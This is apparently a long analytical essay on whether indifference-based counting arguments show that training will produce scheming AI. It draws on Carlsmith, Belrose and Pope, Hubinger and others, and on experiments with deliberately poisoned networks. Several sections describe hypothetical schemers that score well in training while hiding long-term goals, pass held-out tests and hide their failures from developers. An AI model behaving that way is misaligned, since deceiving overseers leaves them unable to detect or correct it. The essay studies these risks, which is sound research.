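In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson argues that Huemer gets this result by assuming that the chance stays the same. A sceptic could propose a rival hypothesis that the chance is stable for the first i runs and then drops to zero. Both hypotheses fit the record equally well. If they start with equal probability, the prediction for the next run tends towards 1/2 as the record grows, as if we had learned nothing. Smithson then looks for a fairer way to divide up the possibilities and considers every function that assigns a chance to each moment. He finds that indifference over all these functions also supports the sceptic.

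Smithson seems right that indifference alone can't justify learning from experience. But the objection is weaker for repeated runs of one training method, because developers have good reason to think the chance is the same in each run. They use the same code and data each time, and draw new random numbers independently. That reason comes from knowing how training works. It no longer applies when they change the architecture or train a much larger network, which is often when people most want a forecast.

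### Symmetry and maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to give Bertrand's problem a single answer without knowing how the chord is drawn. According to the encyclopedia article *Bertrand paradox (probability)*, he reasoned that the answer should not depend on the circle's size or position because the problem doesn't mention either. Straws thrown all over a floor with a small circle drawn on it form chords where they cross the circle. If moving the circle should not change the distribution of these chords, their distance from the centre must be uniformly distributed, and the answer is 1/2. A letter on Cut the Knot's *Bertrand's Paradox* page reports that Charles Tyler confirmed this by throwing straws until he had 128 hits. The letter also quotes Jaynes as claiming that his approach is more useful in practice, not that it is more correct in principle.

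Tyler's experiment confirms what happens when people throw straws, but it can't show that someone else's random chord came from a thrown straw. Alon Drory, whose argument appears in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015), argues that all three of Bertrand's answers follow from the same symmetries that Jaynes used. This could be true because the effect of moving the circle depends on what moves with it. If the straws stay where they are, only the answer 1/2 remains unchanged. But if we move the circle and then repeat the whole procedure inside it, each of the three procedures gives the same answer as before.

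The three-bit code shows another way for symmetry to fail. If we know nothing about the strings, we might require that exchanging any two of them leave our probabilities unchanged. Every string then has probability 1/8, so 00 has probability 5/8 and 11 has 1/8. We might also require that exchanging the labels 0 and 1 in the outputs make no difference, but then 00 and 11 must be equally likely, so no distribution meets both requirements.

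Norton thinks this is a general problem. Each thing we don't know gives us another symmetry to respect, so the more ignorant we are, the more likely the requirements are to contradict one another. He proves that they do for an unknown number between 0 and 1. Many ways of relabelling such numbers are perfectly symmetric, meaning that applying one twice restores the original number, but no probability distribution stays the same under all of them.

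In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) relies on a second tool, maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the rule is to choose the distribution with the largest value of

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

that agrees with what we know. This is useful if we know something, such as an average. If we know only that there are n possibilities, H is largest when each has probability 1/n, and we are back to the principle of indifference. For the four functions in the example the maximum is 2 bits, with 1/4 for each function. For the eight strings it is 3 bits, with 1/8 for each string. The rule doesn't tell us which of these lists to use.

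### Can ignorance be a probability at all?

Norton blames the failures of the principle of indifference on the assumption that a probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, rather than on the principle itself. He borrows an example from John Maynard Keynes about a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If we know nothing else, the principle gives each country a probability of 1/3. But if we combine Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, there are only two possibilities, and France gets 1/2.

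Norton accepts both judgements of indifference. He concludes that a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in "Ireland", in "the British Isles", and in every other claim that could be true or false. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the probability of the British Isles has to be the sum of the probabilities of its two parts. Norton therefore drops the addition rule and assigns all these claims a single degree of belief, I, which lies between certainty and complete disbelief and is not a number.

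In "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence", Roger White treats much the same result as a sign that somebody has misjudged the evidence. The British Isles include more than Ireland, so we surely have more reason to believe that the man comes from the British Isles than that he comes from Ireland. But if we have exactly as much reason to believe "France" as "Ireland", and exactly as much to believe "France" as "the British Isles", then we have equal reason to believe "Ireland" and "the British Isles". White would conclude that at least one of the comparisons with France was wrong. He doesn't think the contradiction counts against the principle of indifference, because it arises before anybody assigns numerical probabilities.

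White and Norton disagree about whether we can be equally ignorant of a claim and of a broader claim that includes it. White's answer seems better when one claim obviously includes the other, as here. However, it shows only that we have made a mistake somewhere, not which comparison to give up, so it doesn't help us choose between functions and strings. Norton avoids that choice, but he says himself that his ignorant state resists both addition and updating on evidence. A vault owner who adopted it could not calculate expected harm or learn anything from 98 successful training runs.

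A less drastic alternative is to use a set of probability distributions. Somebody who can't choose between the three rows of the table could say that the probability of harm is between 3/8 and 3/4. This suits Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability distribution is justified. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, thinks that we start with such uncertainty, and that it is a "cognitive achievement" to be able to properly treat something as a known risk. He objects that indifference principles make this achievement trivial.

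White has a well-known argument against using sets of distributions to represent ignorance. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim p is true, so your set of distributions includes every probability for p from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether p is true covers both faces of a fair coin. She writes "p" on one side and "not p" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. She tosses the coin and it lands with "p" showing.

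You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if p is true, so you must give the two the same probability. Before the toss, you gave heads a probability of 1/2. Either you now have no idea whether a fair coin landed heads, or the toss has somehow moved you from complete uncertainty about p to a probability of exactly 1/2. You would face the same choice if "not p" had come up. White thinks it more sensible to have given p a probability of 1/2 from the beginning. A defender of sets of probabilities can accept that you now have no idea how the coin landed, because the face you saw connects the result to a claim you know nothing about. But it is still odd that looking at a coin should make you less sure how it landed, when you knew in advance that this would happen whichever face came up.

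Very wide sets have a more practical drawback for studying training. If the set contains every possible distribution over sequences of runs, some of them will predict a harmful program next however many safe ones have come before. The probability of harm then stays anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever the evidence. Huemer argues along similar lines that if initial probabilities are entirely indeterminate, later ones will be too, because we need P(h and e) and P(e) to work out the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e. He allows that a set confined to less extreme distributions usually narrows as evidence comes in. But then we need a reason to exclude the extreme ones, and ignorance doesn't provide it. (How to make decisions with a set of distributions is a separate problem.)

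Norton also doubts that a set of many distributions can faithfully represent a state that doesn't obey the rule of addition, since each distribution in the set obeys it.

### An argument about bets and measures

In May 2026, two participants in an online AI safety discussion argued about whether Bertrand's paradox undermines counting arguments. One held that "random" has no meaning until someone specifies the sampling process. He compared a counting argument to a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as big as Africa. Counting possible AI goals, he said, requires projecting complicated systems onto a simpler space of goals, and the projection can distort the proportions.

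His opponent replied that people can't escape probabilities by refusing to state them. He imagined a bet that would pay a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and cost one cent if it does, with the bettor otherwise unaffected by the outcome. He said that refusing the bet would be absurd and that accepting it would reveal a probability.

It does reveal something, but not much. If the probability of the good outcome is p, the bet is worth taking on average when

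p × 1,000,000,000 > (1 − p) × 0.01

which is true for any p above about 1 in 100 billion. Accepting therefore shows only that the bettor's p is higher than that. The first participant said he would take bets at lopsided odds but avoid those near even odds. Somebody whose probabilities ran from 0.2 to 0.7 might behave like this, paying up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if p is true, selling one for 70 cents or more, and doing neither at prices in between. To get a single probability out of someone's bets, we have to assume that at almost every price they would be willing either to buy or to sell.

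The opponent's better argument was that the choice of probability measure may hardly matter. He said that almost every way of spreading probability over possible minds gives friendly minds a tiny share, unless one builds in very specific information to favour them. He suggested imagining every possible setting of the weights in an enormous network. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and he said a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

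The first participant called this a counting argument about counting arguments. "Almost all measures" needs a measure over measures, which raises the same difficulty. He also offered a comparison with biology. Perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce an animal with legs. Yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly, because it doesn't draw DNA sequences at random.

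If every serious candidate for Q makes harm probable, we can forecast harm without choosing among them. But a count over all weight settings is a poor candidate because it mostly covers networks that would never fit the training data, and even a count restricted to fitting programs leaves out inductive bias. The legs example is also limited, because selection favoured legs for helping animals survive and reproduce, while the training loss can't favour one fitting program over another in this way.

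By the end, the two were closer than they had seemed. The first participant granted that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. His opponent put the chance of friendliness at practically zero for a random network, perhaps 20% after a first stage of training on large amounts of data, and perhaps 50% after further training, though he said he had made these figures up on the spot. On his account, then, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on the details of training. Joe Carlsmith, who takes scheming seriously partly because of counting arguments, and his critics Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope also disagree about how much such arguments show without those details.

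### If the uniform prior fails

Refuting an argument for a probability doesn't prove the probability wrong, let alone too high or too low. Suppose someone assigns harm a probability of 3/4 because three of the four functions are harmful. We can object that she could just as well have counted strings. But this objection gives us no reason to believe 3/8, the result of counting strings, because that result rests on the same kind of assumption.

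One way to select a three-bit string is to try them in numerical order from 000 and keep the first that fits the training data. Since all eight fit, this method always returns 000, and the program outputs 00, as the developers wanted. Another method starts from 111 and works down, so it always returns 111, and the program outputs 11. Neither method gives all the strings or outputs equal probability, and neither takes harm into account, yet the first gives the developers as good a result as an ally would, and the second gives them as bad a result as an adversary would.

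Someone who has learned only that the uniform distribution lacks support can't tell which method she is dealing with. Concluding that the danger has gone away would be the same mistake as concluding that she must expect the worst. To decide between them, she would only need to find out where the search starts.

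## What did the dispute over counting arguments settle?

Two counting arguments in Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* started a long public dispute. The report examines how likely ordinary training is to produce a schemer. It assumes a system that is advanced enough to understand that it is in training and that scores well because it is pursuing some goal, then considers what sort of goal that would be.

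A system that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal, close to what training rewards. A schemer has more freedom. Training scores a system on a limited stretch of behaviour, called an episode, and almost any goal about what happens after the episode could give the system a reason to score well now, since a system that does badly may have its goals changed. Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument runs as follows:

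1. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well.
2. A schemer can score well with a very wide range of goals.
3. In this sense, more of the high-scoring systems are schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith presents this argument but doesn't base his own view on it, because training might actively favour non-schemers. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, on which there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so without a further reason to think training won't select a schemer, we should assign substantial probability to that outcome. He calls this argument "not especially principled", but it influences his view.

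Neither version of the counting argument treats training as an adversary, which could choose a schemer even if only one existed. The strict version works only if the selection distribution Q doesn't favor non-schemers strongly enough to offset their smaller number. The hazy version assumes less, and someone could accept it while thinking that scheming is improbable.

### The parody

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) answer with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs. An overfitting network matches the training examples without learning the pattern behind them, so it can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore more overfitting networks than generalising ones, and by the logic of a counting argument, we should expect training to select one that overfits.

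Their example comes from an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add pairs of numbers with up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The training set had 992 pairs. The number of functions that give the right answer on all 992 is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Belrose and Pope say that the proportion of fitting functions that get more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard software to compute. We can bound it by hand by taking all N unseen pairs as the test. There are fewer than 2^N ways to choose half of the pairs, and a function picked at random gets every pair in a given half right with probability (1/19,999)^(N/2). Multiplying these, with N close to 100 million, puts the proportion below 1 in 10^184,000,000. The networks do generalise to new pairs,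 but if training picked fitting functions at random, nobody would ever have seen a network learn to add from these examples.

The parody also wrongly implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the extra ones do badly on new inputs. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else, so an inability to represent the bad functions can't explain this result.

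The parody also counts against the hazy argument. There seem to be many ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so by the same reasoning overfitting deserves substantial probability. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference in both cases.

To see how much the addition example establishes, it helps to split the odds of a bad program into two factors:

P(bad) / P(good) = (number of bad programs / number of good ones) × (average Q of a bad program / average Q of a good one)

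Counting shows only how heavily bad functions outnumber good ones. For addition the ratio is above 10^184,000,000, and the network's inductive bias still overcame it. So even an enormous majority of bad functions is very little help in predicting what training will produce. Ryan Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger, two alignment researchers who objected to the essay, both agreed that a uniform distribution over functions is the wrong place to start.

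### Functions, or the code that computes them?

Greenblatt objected that the parody attacks an argument nobody serious had made. Carlsmith himself had said that one can't infer "probably a schemer" directly from "more schemers", and earlier writers had talked about "bits" and "complexity", terms that make little sense if every function counts equally.

Hubinger argued that the error was in the counting itself. In his example, a learner sees some points that lie on a straight line. A huge number of programs compute that line, because one can take the shortest such program and add comments or other material that has no effect. The mistake is to count all of these as one way to continue the line, and then to conclude that the learner will memorise the points because there are countless ways to memorise them and do something else elsewhere.

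In the addition problem, the same style of argument that predicted overfitting predicts generalisation once we count strings instead of functions. Suppose that a program is a string of 100,000 bits, that instructions for adding take up 1,000 of them, and that the machine ignores whatever follows the instructions. The remaining 99,000 bits can take any values, so at least 2^99,000 strings add correctly. A program that stores the 992 answers as if they were unrelated facts needs about 14,174 bits for the answers alone (992 × log₂ 19,999), which leaves at most 85,826 bits free. Programs that add therefore outnumber programs that memorise in this way by a factor of at least 2^13,174.

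This defends counting against the parody, but it isn't enough to forecast scheming. A program could also add correctly except under some condition that never occurs in the training data. If the exception takes 30 extra bits, each such program has only 2^−30 as many strings as the plain adder, but there may be very many possible exceptions, and their combined share needn't be small. A schemer seems more like a capable program with an unwanted addition than like a table of memorised answers, so counting gives much weaker evidence against scheming than against memorisation.

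Belrose and Pope replied that the counting argument was most naturally read as a count of functions, grouped by their corresponding goals, and that counts over parameters or programs were weaker still. They also pointed to a talk in which Hubinger had compared three kinds of AI system to Jesus Christ, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal. The Christ-like system has exactly the goals its developers want, the Luther-like one follows an outside source that tells it what they want, and the Pascal-like one behaves well because it expects to be punished otherwise. Hubinger had said that there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything. These numbers matter only if the individual systems have roughly similar probabilities, an assumption that looks a lot like indifference.

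Greenblatt agreed that "one Christ" can't be right as a count of weight settings, since many settings compute the same function. He thought Hubinger's talk was sloppy but that a sound argument could be recovered from it. Hubinger said the talk was a high-level explanation of the idea, and that his arguments had always been about parameters.

The other answer was that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are already fixed, rather than choosing among programs of different lengths. Belrose wrote that she would be "shocked" if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Hubinger agreed that program length is a badly wrong model of networks in some respects. He had used it because it is easy to reason about, and he wanted his critics to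 use some consistent model, preferably one that didn't already predict overfitting. He also said he had no airtight proof that deception is likely and expected more from experiments than from theory.

Hubinger seems right that the failure of a count over functions can't refute a count over weights. But nobody has carried out the second count. We would need to know what share of the weight settings that fit a large training set belong to schemers, and how far gradient descent departs from sampling those settings at random. The string example has a definite answer only because it stipulates how many bits each kind of program needs.

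### What should people have expected beforehand?

Carlsmith accepted that his hazy argument would have led people to take overfitting seriously, but denied that this would have been a mistake. He imagined that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems sensible to give "Chinese" a high probability (counting alone would give 1,000/1,101, or about 91%). Suppose we then learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, in a town with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have misled us about that day, but Carlsmith didn't think this should change our view of the restaurant much. He asked what better method his critics could offer.

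Carlsmith's reply is a good one to a single failure, but networks have generalised on many tasks where counting arguments implied they would not. The calculation that gives 99% confidence in the SmartVault's reporter after 98 good runs gives a counting argument less than a 1% chance of being right after a hundred failures. But this calculation assumes that scheming is the next case in the same series, and Carlsmith's reply depends on scheming not belonging to that series.

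Carlsmith contrasted the golf story with one where Bob visits a different city and goes out of his way to find a Mexican restaurant, which would be evidence about what Bob likes to eat. Likewise, the fact that networks generalise could be evidence against scheming if it showed that training favours some property that non-schemers have and schemers lack. Carlsmith asked what this property might be. "Behaving the same way on training data and test data" doesn't obviously work, since a schemer pursues the same goal on both.

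Simplicity is the most obvious candidate, but some people have argued that it favours schemers. A schemer's goal can be as simple as you like, because nearly any long-term goal will motivate good behaviour in training, while a non-schemer's goal has to match something complicated. Belrose and Pope parody this too, by arguing that a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting, because an overfitting network could compute something very simple outside the training set, such as a constant. This parody is weaker than the one about counting because, as Carlsmith pointed out, a program that fits all the data and then abruptly does something else isn't intuitively simple. In the string example, a constant output elsewhere doesn't reduce the 14,174 bits of memorised answers.

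Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the simplicity argument for schemers either. He thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more than the savings from a simpler goal.

He also pressed Belrose and Pope on what should replace indifference. If one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, the chance that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass seems to be about one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to pick murderers fairly, as manufacturers design dice. This estimate doesn't require a uniform distribution. The thousand probabilities have to add up to 1, so they average 0.001, and we would need evidence about Snodgrass in particular to give him much more than that. Similarly, we would need specific information to consider one precise goal likely. Training examples are specific information, however, and the dispute is about how much of the remaining choice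 they and the inductive bias settle together.

### "Many ways to perform well in training"

The argument resumed after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, they ask why an AI would pursue anything other than what it was trained to pursue, and answer that there are many ways to perform well in training. Zack Davis, a writer on AI and rationality, quoted this in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay as the kind of reasoning it had refuted. He disliked much of the essay, including its wholesale rejection of indifference, but initially gave it a "very grudging" +9 for that refutation. He lowered the score to +1 after reading a reply by Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher.

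Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of one argument. The list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on is much longer than the list containing only "the goal is helpfulness". The string "the goal is" is also shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops there, whatever bits follow can serve as its goal. As in the three-bit code, a shorter description leaves more bits free and so covers more strings. Neither form of the argument implies that networks should overfit.

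His other point was about evidence. If a system is capable enough and wants something in the long term, giving the right answers in training is usually the best way to get it, whatever it wants. The data then can't distinguish the schemer from the system the developers hoped for:

P(schemer | data) / P(non-schemer | data) = P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) × P(data | schemer) / P(data | non-schemer)

If both kinds of system would produce the same good results, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a network on held-out examples, but a capable schemer would have a reason to pass that test too. This seems to me the most important difference between overfitting and scheming, and it makes the long record of networks passing the test much weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting.

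Davis had suggested that deception is more complicated than honesty because it takes long-term planning. Byrnes answered that the argument concerns powerful systems, which by assumption can already plan. Scheming would then need no extra planning ability, but a non-schemer could have the same abilities and use them for the task. Byrnes accepted that deception also takes more computation, since the system has to track both the truth and its story, and that this counts against scheming, though he thought the effect might be tiny. Davis replied that he had been assuming that networks favour programs that run quickly, and that he should have said so. Nobody in the discussion measured how much networks favour such programs.

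Byrnes also limited his own claim, saying that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger when there are other reasons to think a system can't scheme towards misaligned goals. He thought this was true of simple game-playing networks and was unsure about current language models.

Davis still wondered what counting adds once we weight the possibilities. Counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance. But suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. If we start with equal probabilities for the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the seven values from 0.57 to 0.63 end up with about 98% of the probability, even though the other 94 values far outnumber them.

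Another participant replied that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities, and that unwanted goals still come out more likely under every reasonable weighting. Davis responded that this argument would seem to rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in languages they had no instruction training in. Deep learning has produced all of these, though nobody had derived them from a theory of inductive bias. Davis objected to "you don't get what you train for" as a general law about neural networks. He did not argue that advanced AI is safe, and he noted that the simplest way to generalise from the data need not be the one people want.

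Davis seems right about this. An argument that depends on how programs are weighted is a claim about Q, so whoever makes it has to explain why unwanted programs keep most of the weight. Their number can't be the reason, because there were also many bad ways to add, and those did not keep most of the weight.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges goes further and treats Yudkowsky and Soares's whole case as a counting argument. Gyges compares it to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because so few possible proteins work. Evolution keeps what works and modifies it. The proteins for seeing red and green, for instance, are about 96% similar. AI developers also start from existing systems and from data that people produced, rather than drawing a mind at random from all possible minds.

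Part of this criticism is correct. Gyges quotes Yudkowsky as writing that if we consider minds a million bits wide, a claim that some mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. That supports the claim that some possible mind is dangerous, but it doesn't support any claim about what training typically produces. But Gyges also infers that when Yudkowsky and Soares call aligned preferences "vanishingly unlikely", they must be comparing the sizes of two spaces. They could instead be claiming that the likely programs are themselves misaligned, which would need a different rebuttal. The comparison with evolution has the same limit as the legs example, because the training score can't favour one of two programs that score equally well.

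*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the post behind the May discussion about Bertrand's paradox, is more moderate than Belrose and Pope. It opposes confident predictions about the motives of future AI systems in either direction. One participant in the discussion compared a counting argument to noticing that a mole on your skin is growing. A growing mole is more worrying than one that isn't growing and is a reason to see a doctor, who will learn far more from an examination than from the growth alone. The post's writer agreed. The comparison is apt up to a point, but doctors know from earlier patients how often growing moles turn out to be dangerous, and there is no comparable record for AI systems that could scheme.

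### From "no evidence" to 0.1%

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Rejecting indifference removes a reason for thinking that scheming is likely, but it doesn't support a figure this low, just as it doesn't support 3/8 in the three-bit example. When a commenter objected to the phrase "no evidence", one of the pair replied that negligible evidence could fairly be called that. That may be so, but evidence against scheming is still needed to justify a figure of 0.1%.

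The strength of evidence needed to lower the probability of scheming to 0.1% depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 10% has to move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 999. That requires evidence that is 111 times as probable if training produces a non-schemer as it is if training produces a schemer. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence that is about ten times as probable.

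Belrose and Pope offer some evidence about inductive biases, which they call brief, and they promise a fuller treatment. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. They also say that networks are biased toward functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. They see no plausible account of inductive bias that supports scheming. They add that the language areas of the brain, which also learn by predicting, don't pretend to model language in pursuit of some hidden aim.

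These considerations have some weight, but it is hard to justify a factor of 111 with them. A language model can write out its intermediate steps and then read them, so the depth of the network doesn't limit the length of its reasoning. Useful models already have to give a completely different answer when the word "not" appears in a question. The comparison with a brain area is more reassuring about a network that only predicts text than about a system trained to carry out long plans, and whole human beings do plan and sometimes scheme.

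Belrose and Pope also argue that goals are the wrong thing to count. Some discussions of scheming describe a system with a slot that holds its goal and separate machinery that pursues whatever is in the slot. In such a system, goals explain behaviour, and Huemer's rule might allow us to treat them as equally likely. Belrose and Pope think that a network instead learns many habits that depend on context, and that "goal" is a label people apply afterwards. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that more searching would turn up plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but wouldn't make the system blackmail the administrators.

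The example shows that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it cleverly. But the patient still doesn't get the operation, so the system can fail badly without scheming. Carlsmith answered that people do sometimes buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and that a system that reasons this strategically has goals in a sense strong enough for scheming. Whether training produces such systems is again a factual question. If the goal picture is wrong, that undermines one way of counting schemers and makes scheming a stranger hypothesis, but we still wouldn't know how a system with learned habits will behave in new situations.

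The strongest evidence against counting arguments is probably the record of deep learning. Critics of these arguments say deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalising as people want, or it wouldn't be economically useful. Several commenters thought this gave training too much credit. Developers spent years finding methods that reduce overfitting, and when a network generalises badly they collect different data and try again. This worked because they could see the failures. A scheming system would try to hide its failures, so trial and error might not correct it in the same way.

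The word "spontaneous" also narrows the conclusion, because it excludes scheming that training rewards. Carlsmith added that the essay doesn't address two other arguments in his report. In one, a system acquires a long-term goal early on for unrelated reasons, and starts to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, training changes a system's goal until it reaches the nearest goal that earns the highest reward, which may be a schemer's. Both arguments depend on the path that training takes as well as on the number of places where it could end up. Carlsmith also said he would be happy to give counting arguments less attention if there is good evidence that training disfavours schemers.

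## What do experiments show about the programs training selects?

Carlsmith and his critics argued about the selection distribution Q largely without measuring it. On small tasks, researchers can sample from Q by training a network many times, then test each trained network on examples it has not seen. They can also compare these networks with one that fits the same training data but does very badly on the unseen examples, though they have to build that one on purpose.

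### Networks trained to fail

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, built such networks by "poisoning" the loss. The work came from Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland. Besides the training set, they took a second set of examples from the same source and trained the network to get those wrong:

L(θ) = (1 − β) · average of [−log p] over the training set + β · average of [−log(1 − p)] over the poison set

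Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and β sets how much the poison counts. The first average is an ordinary loss. The second approaches zero only if the network gives the correct label a probability near zero. A large enough network can bring both averages close to zero, and it then fits the original training data well but fails on new examples.

One toy task was to classify red and blue points arranged in a spiral. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new points. The poisoned networks also had near-perfect training accuracy, but they classified less than 53% of new points correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network scored 97.1% on the test images and a poisoned one scored 28.2%, although both had the same architecture and starting weights and labelled every training image correctly. A poisoned network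 could probably score even lower, since guessing among ten digits would give about 10%.

On the spiral problem, the bad networks were also close to the path that ordinary training took. Huang and colleagues saved the weights after every ten passes through the data, restarted training from each saved point with the poisoned loss, and found a bad solution near every one. So we can't explain the success of ordinary training by supposing that bad solutions don't exist or lie far from where training starts. Assuming adversarial selection would also have given a very poor forecast here, since an adversary choosing from the same networks would have picked one with accuracy below 53% on the spiral.

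### A bad starting point

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found bad networks using only the training images, whereas Huang and colleagues needed correctly labelled extra examples. They made several copies of each image, blanked out some pixels, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it memorised the labels. Then they trained the same network on the correct labels with plain SGD.

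The table gives test accuracy for ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Method used with the correct labels | Random starting weights | Weights that had memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
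| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images, and momentum means each step partly continues the previous ones. Developers routinely use all three additions. Each repaired most of the damage, and two together repaired nearly all of it.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, relative to the size of the final weights. Plain SGD moved about 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the memorised one, apparently because a small correction was enough to fit the true labels. With all three additions it moved 12.4. Plain SGD therefore tends to stop at a program near where it began that fits the training data, whether or not it is a good solution, and random starting weights happen to be a good place to begin.

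The fitting programs and the update rule are the same in both columns of the table's first row. Only the starting weights differ, and changing them lowers the accuracy by almost 29 points. Someone had to arrange the worse start deliberately, but developers now routinely train from weights that an earlier stage produced, and nobody chooses those weights for their effect on the next stage.

### Gradient descent or volume?

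If plain SGD mostly finds whatever solution is nearby, something else must explain why good solutions are nearby. Huang and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-18 with 269,722 parameters and a linear model with 298,369 parameters on CIFAR-10. SGD fitted both models perfectly to the training images, but the network classified 92% of the test images correctly and the linear model 49%. They then trained another network with 13 different methods, two of which use no gradients, and every resulting network did far better than the linear model. The network's structure seems to matter more than the method used to find its parameters.

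Huang and colleagues explain this by the amount of room that solutions take up. Each setting of the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Around each solution is a basin, a region where the loss stays below some cutoff. In N dimensions, doubling a basin's radius multiplies its volume by 2^N. With 269,722 dimensions, a radius only 10% larger makes the volume about 10^11,164 times as large. They estimated the size of real basins by measuring the distance to the edge in 3,000 random directions. On the house-number task, the basins of good solutions were at least 10^10,000 times larger in volume than those of poisoned ones. A random search of this space would almost never land in a particular bad basin.

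Researchers call this the volume hypothesis. A rival view is that gradient-based training itself tends towards solutions that generalise. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reviews work on this idea.

One can separate the two explanations by removing gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a method they call Guess & Check. They drew every parameter of a small image classifier at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it labelled all the training images correctly, and otherwise drew again. This is only practical with very little data, and their training sets had between 2 and 32 images. If a random network had an even chance of getting each image right, independently of the others, fitting 32 images would take about 4 billion guesses.

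The classifier had more than 10,000 parameters and could fit its training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. But the networks that Chiang and colleagues found by guessing did about as well on the test images as networks with similar loss trained by SGD. Without matching for loss, SGD does much better, because guessing mostly finds networks with higher loss, and among networks that label every training image correctly, those with lower loss do better on new images. Gradient descent therefore helps at least by lowering the loss. Chiang and colleagues also tried gradient-free searches on larger training sets and found similar accuracy, but they conceded that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

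### Does SGD find the same functions as a random draw?

Networks with similar accuracy could still have learned different programs, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often each individual function appeared in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and repeated this a million times from different random weights. For each trained network, they recorded the labels it gave to 100 test images. There are 2^100 ways to label those images, about 1.3 × 10^30, and they argue that a network this large could produce any of them while fitting the training data.

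They also estimated how often each labelling would appear among networks with random weights that fit the training data. Drawing random weights until a network fits is infeasible with 10,000 training images, so they used a Gaussian process, which gives the exact answer for infinitely wide networks and a good approximation for wide ones.

The distributions for SGD and random weights were very similar. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability in both. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random weights. If all 2^100 labellings were equally likely, the average error would be 50%. Only 166,751 of them make three errors or fewer, and their combined probability would be roughly 1 in 10^25.

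This is strong evidence for Hubinger's reply to the parody about overfitting, which was that the parody mistakenly counts functions instead of parameters. On this task, a uniform distribution over functions predicts that the network will be useless, while a random draw of weights predicts almost exactly what SGD does. Mingard and colleagues also found differences that depend on the optimiser and its settings, which they describe as second-order. The match between random draws and SGD holds for ordinary random starts, so it doesn't conflict with the worse results that Liu and colleagues got by choosing a different start.

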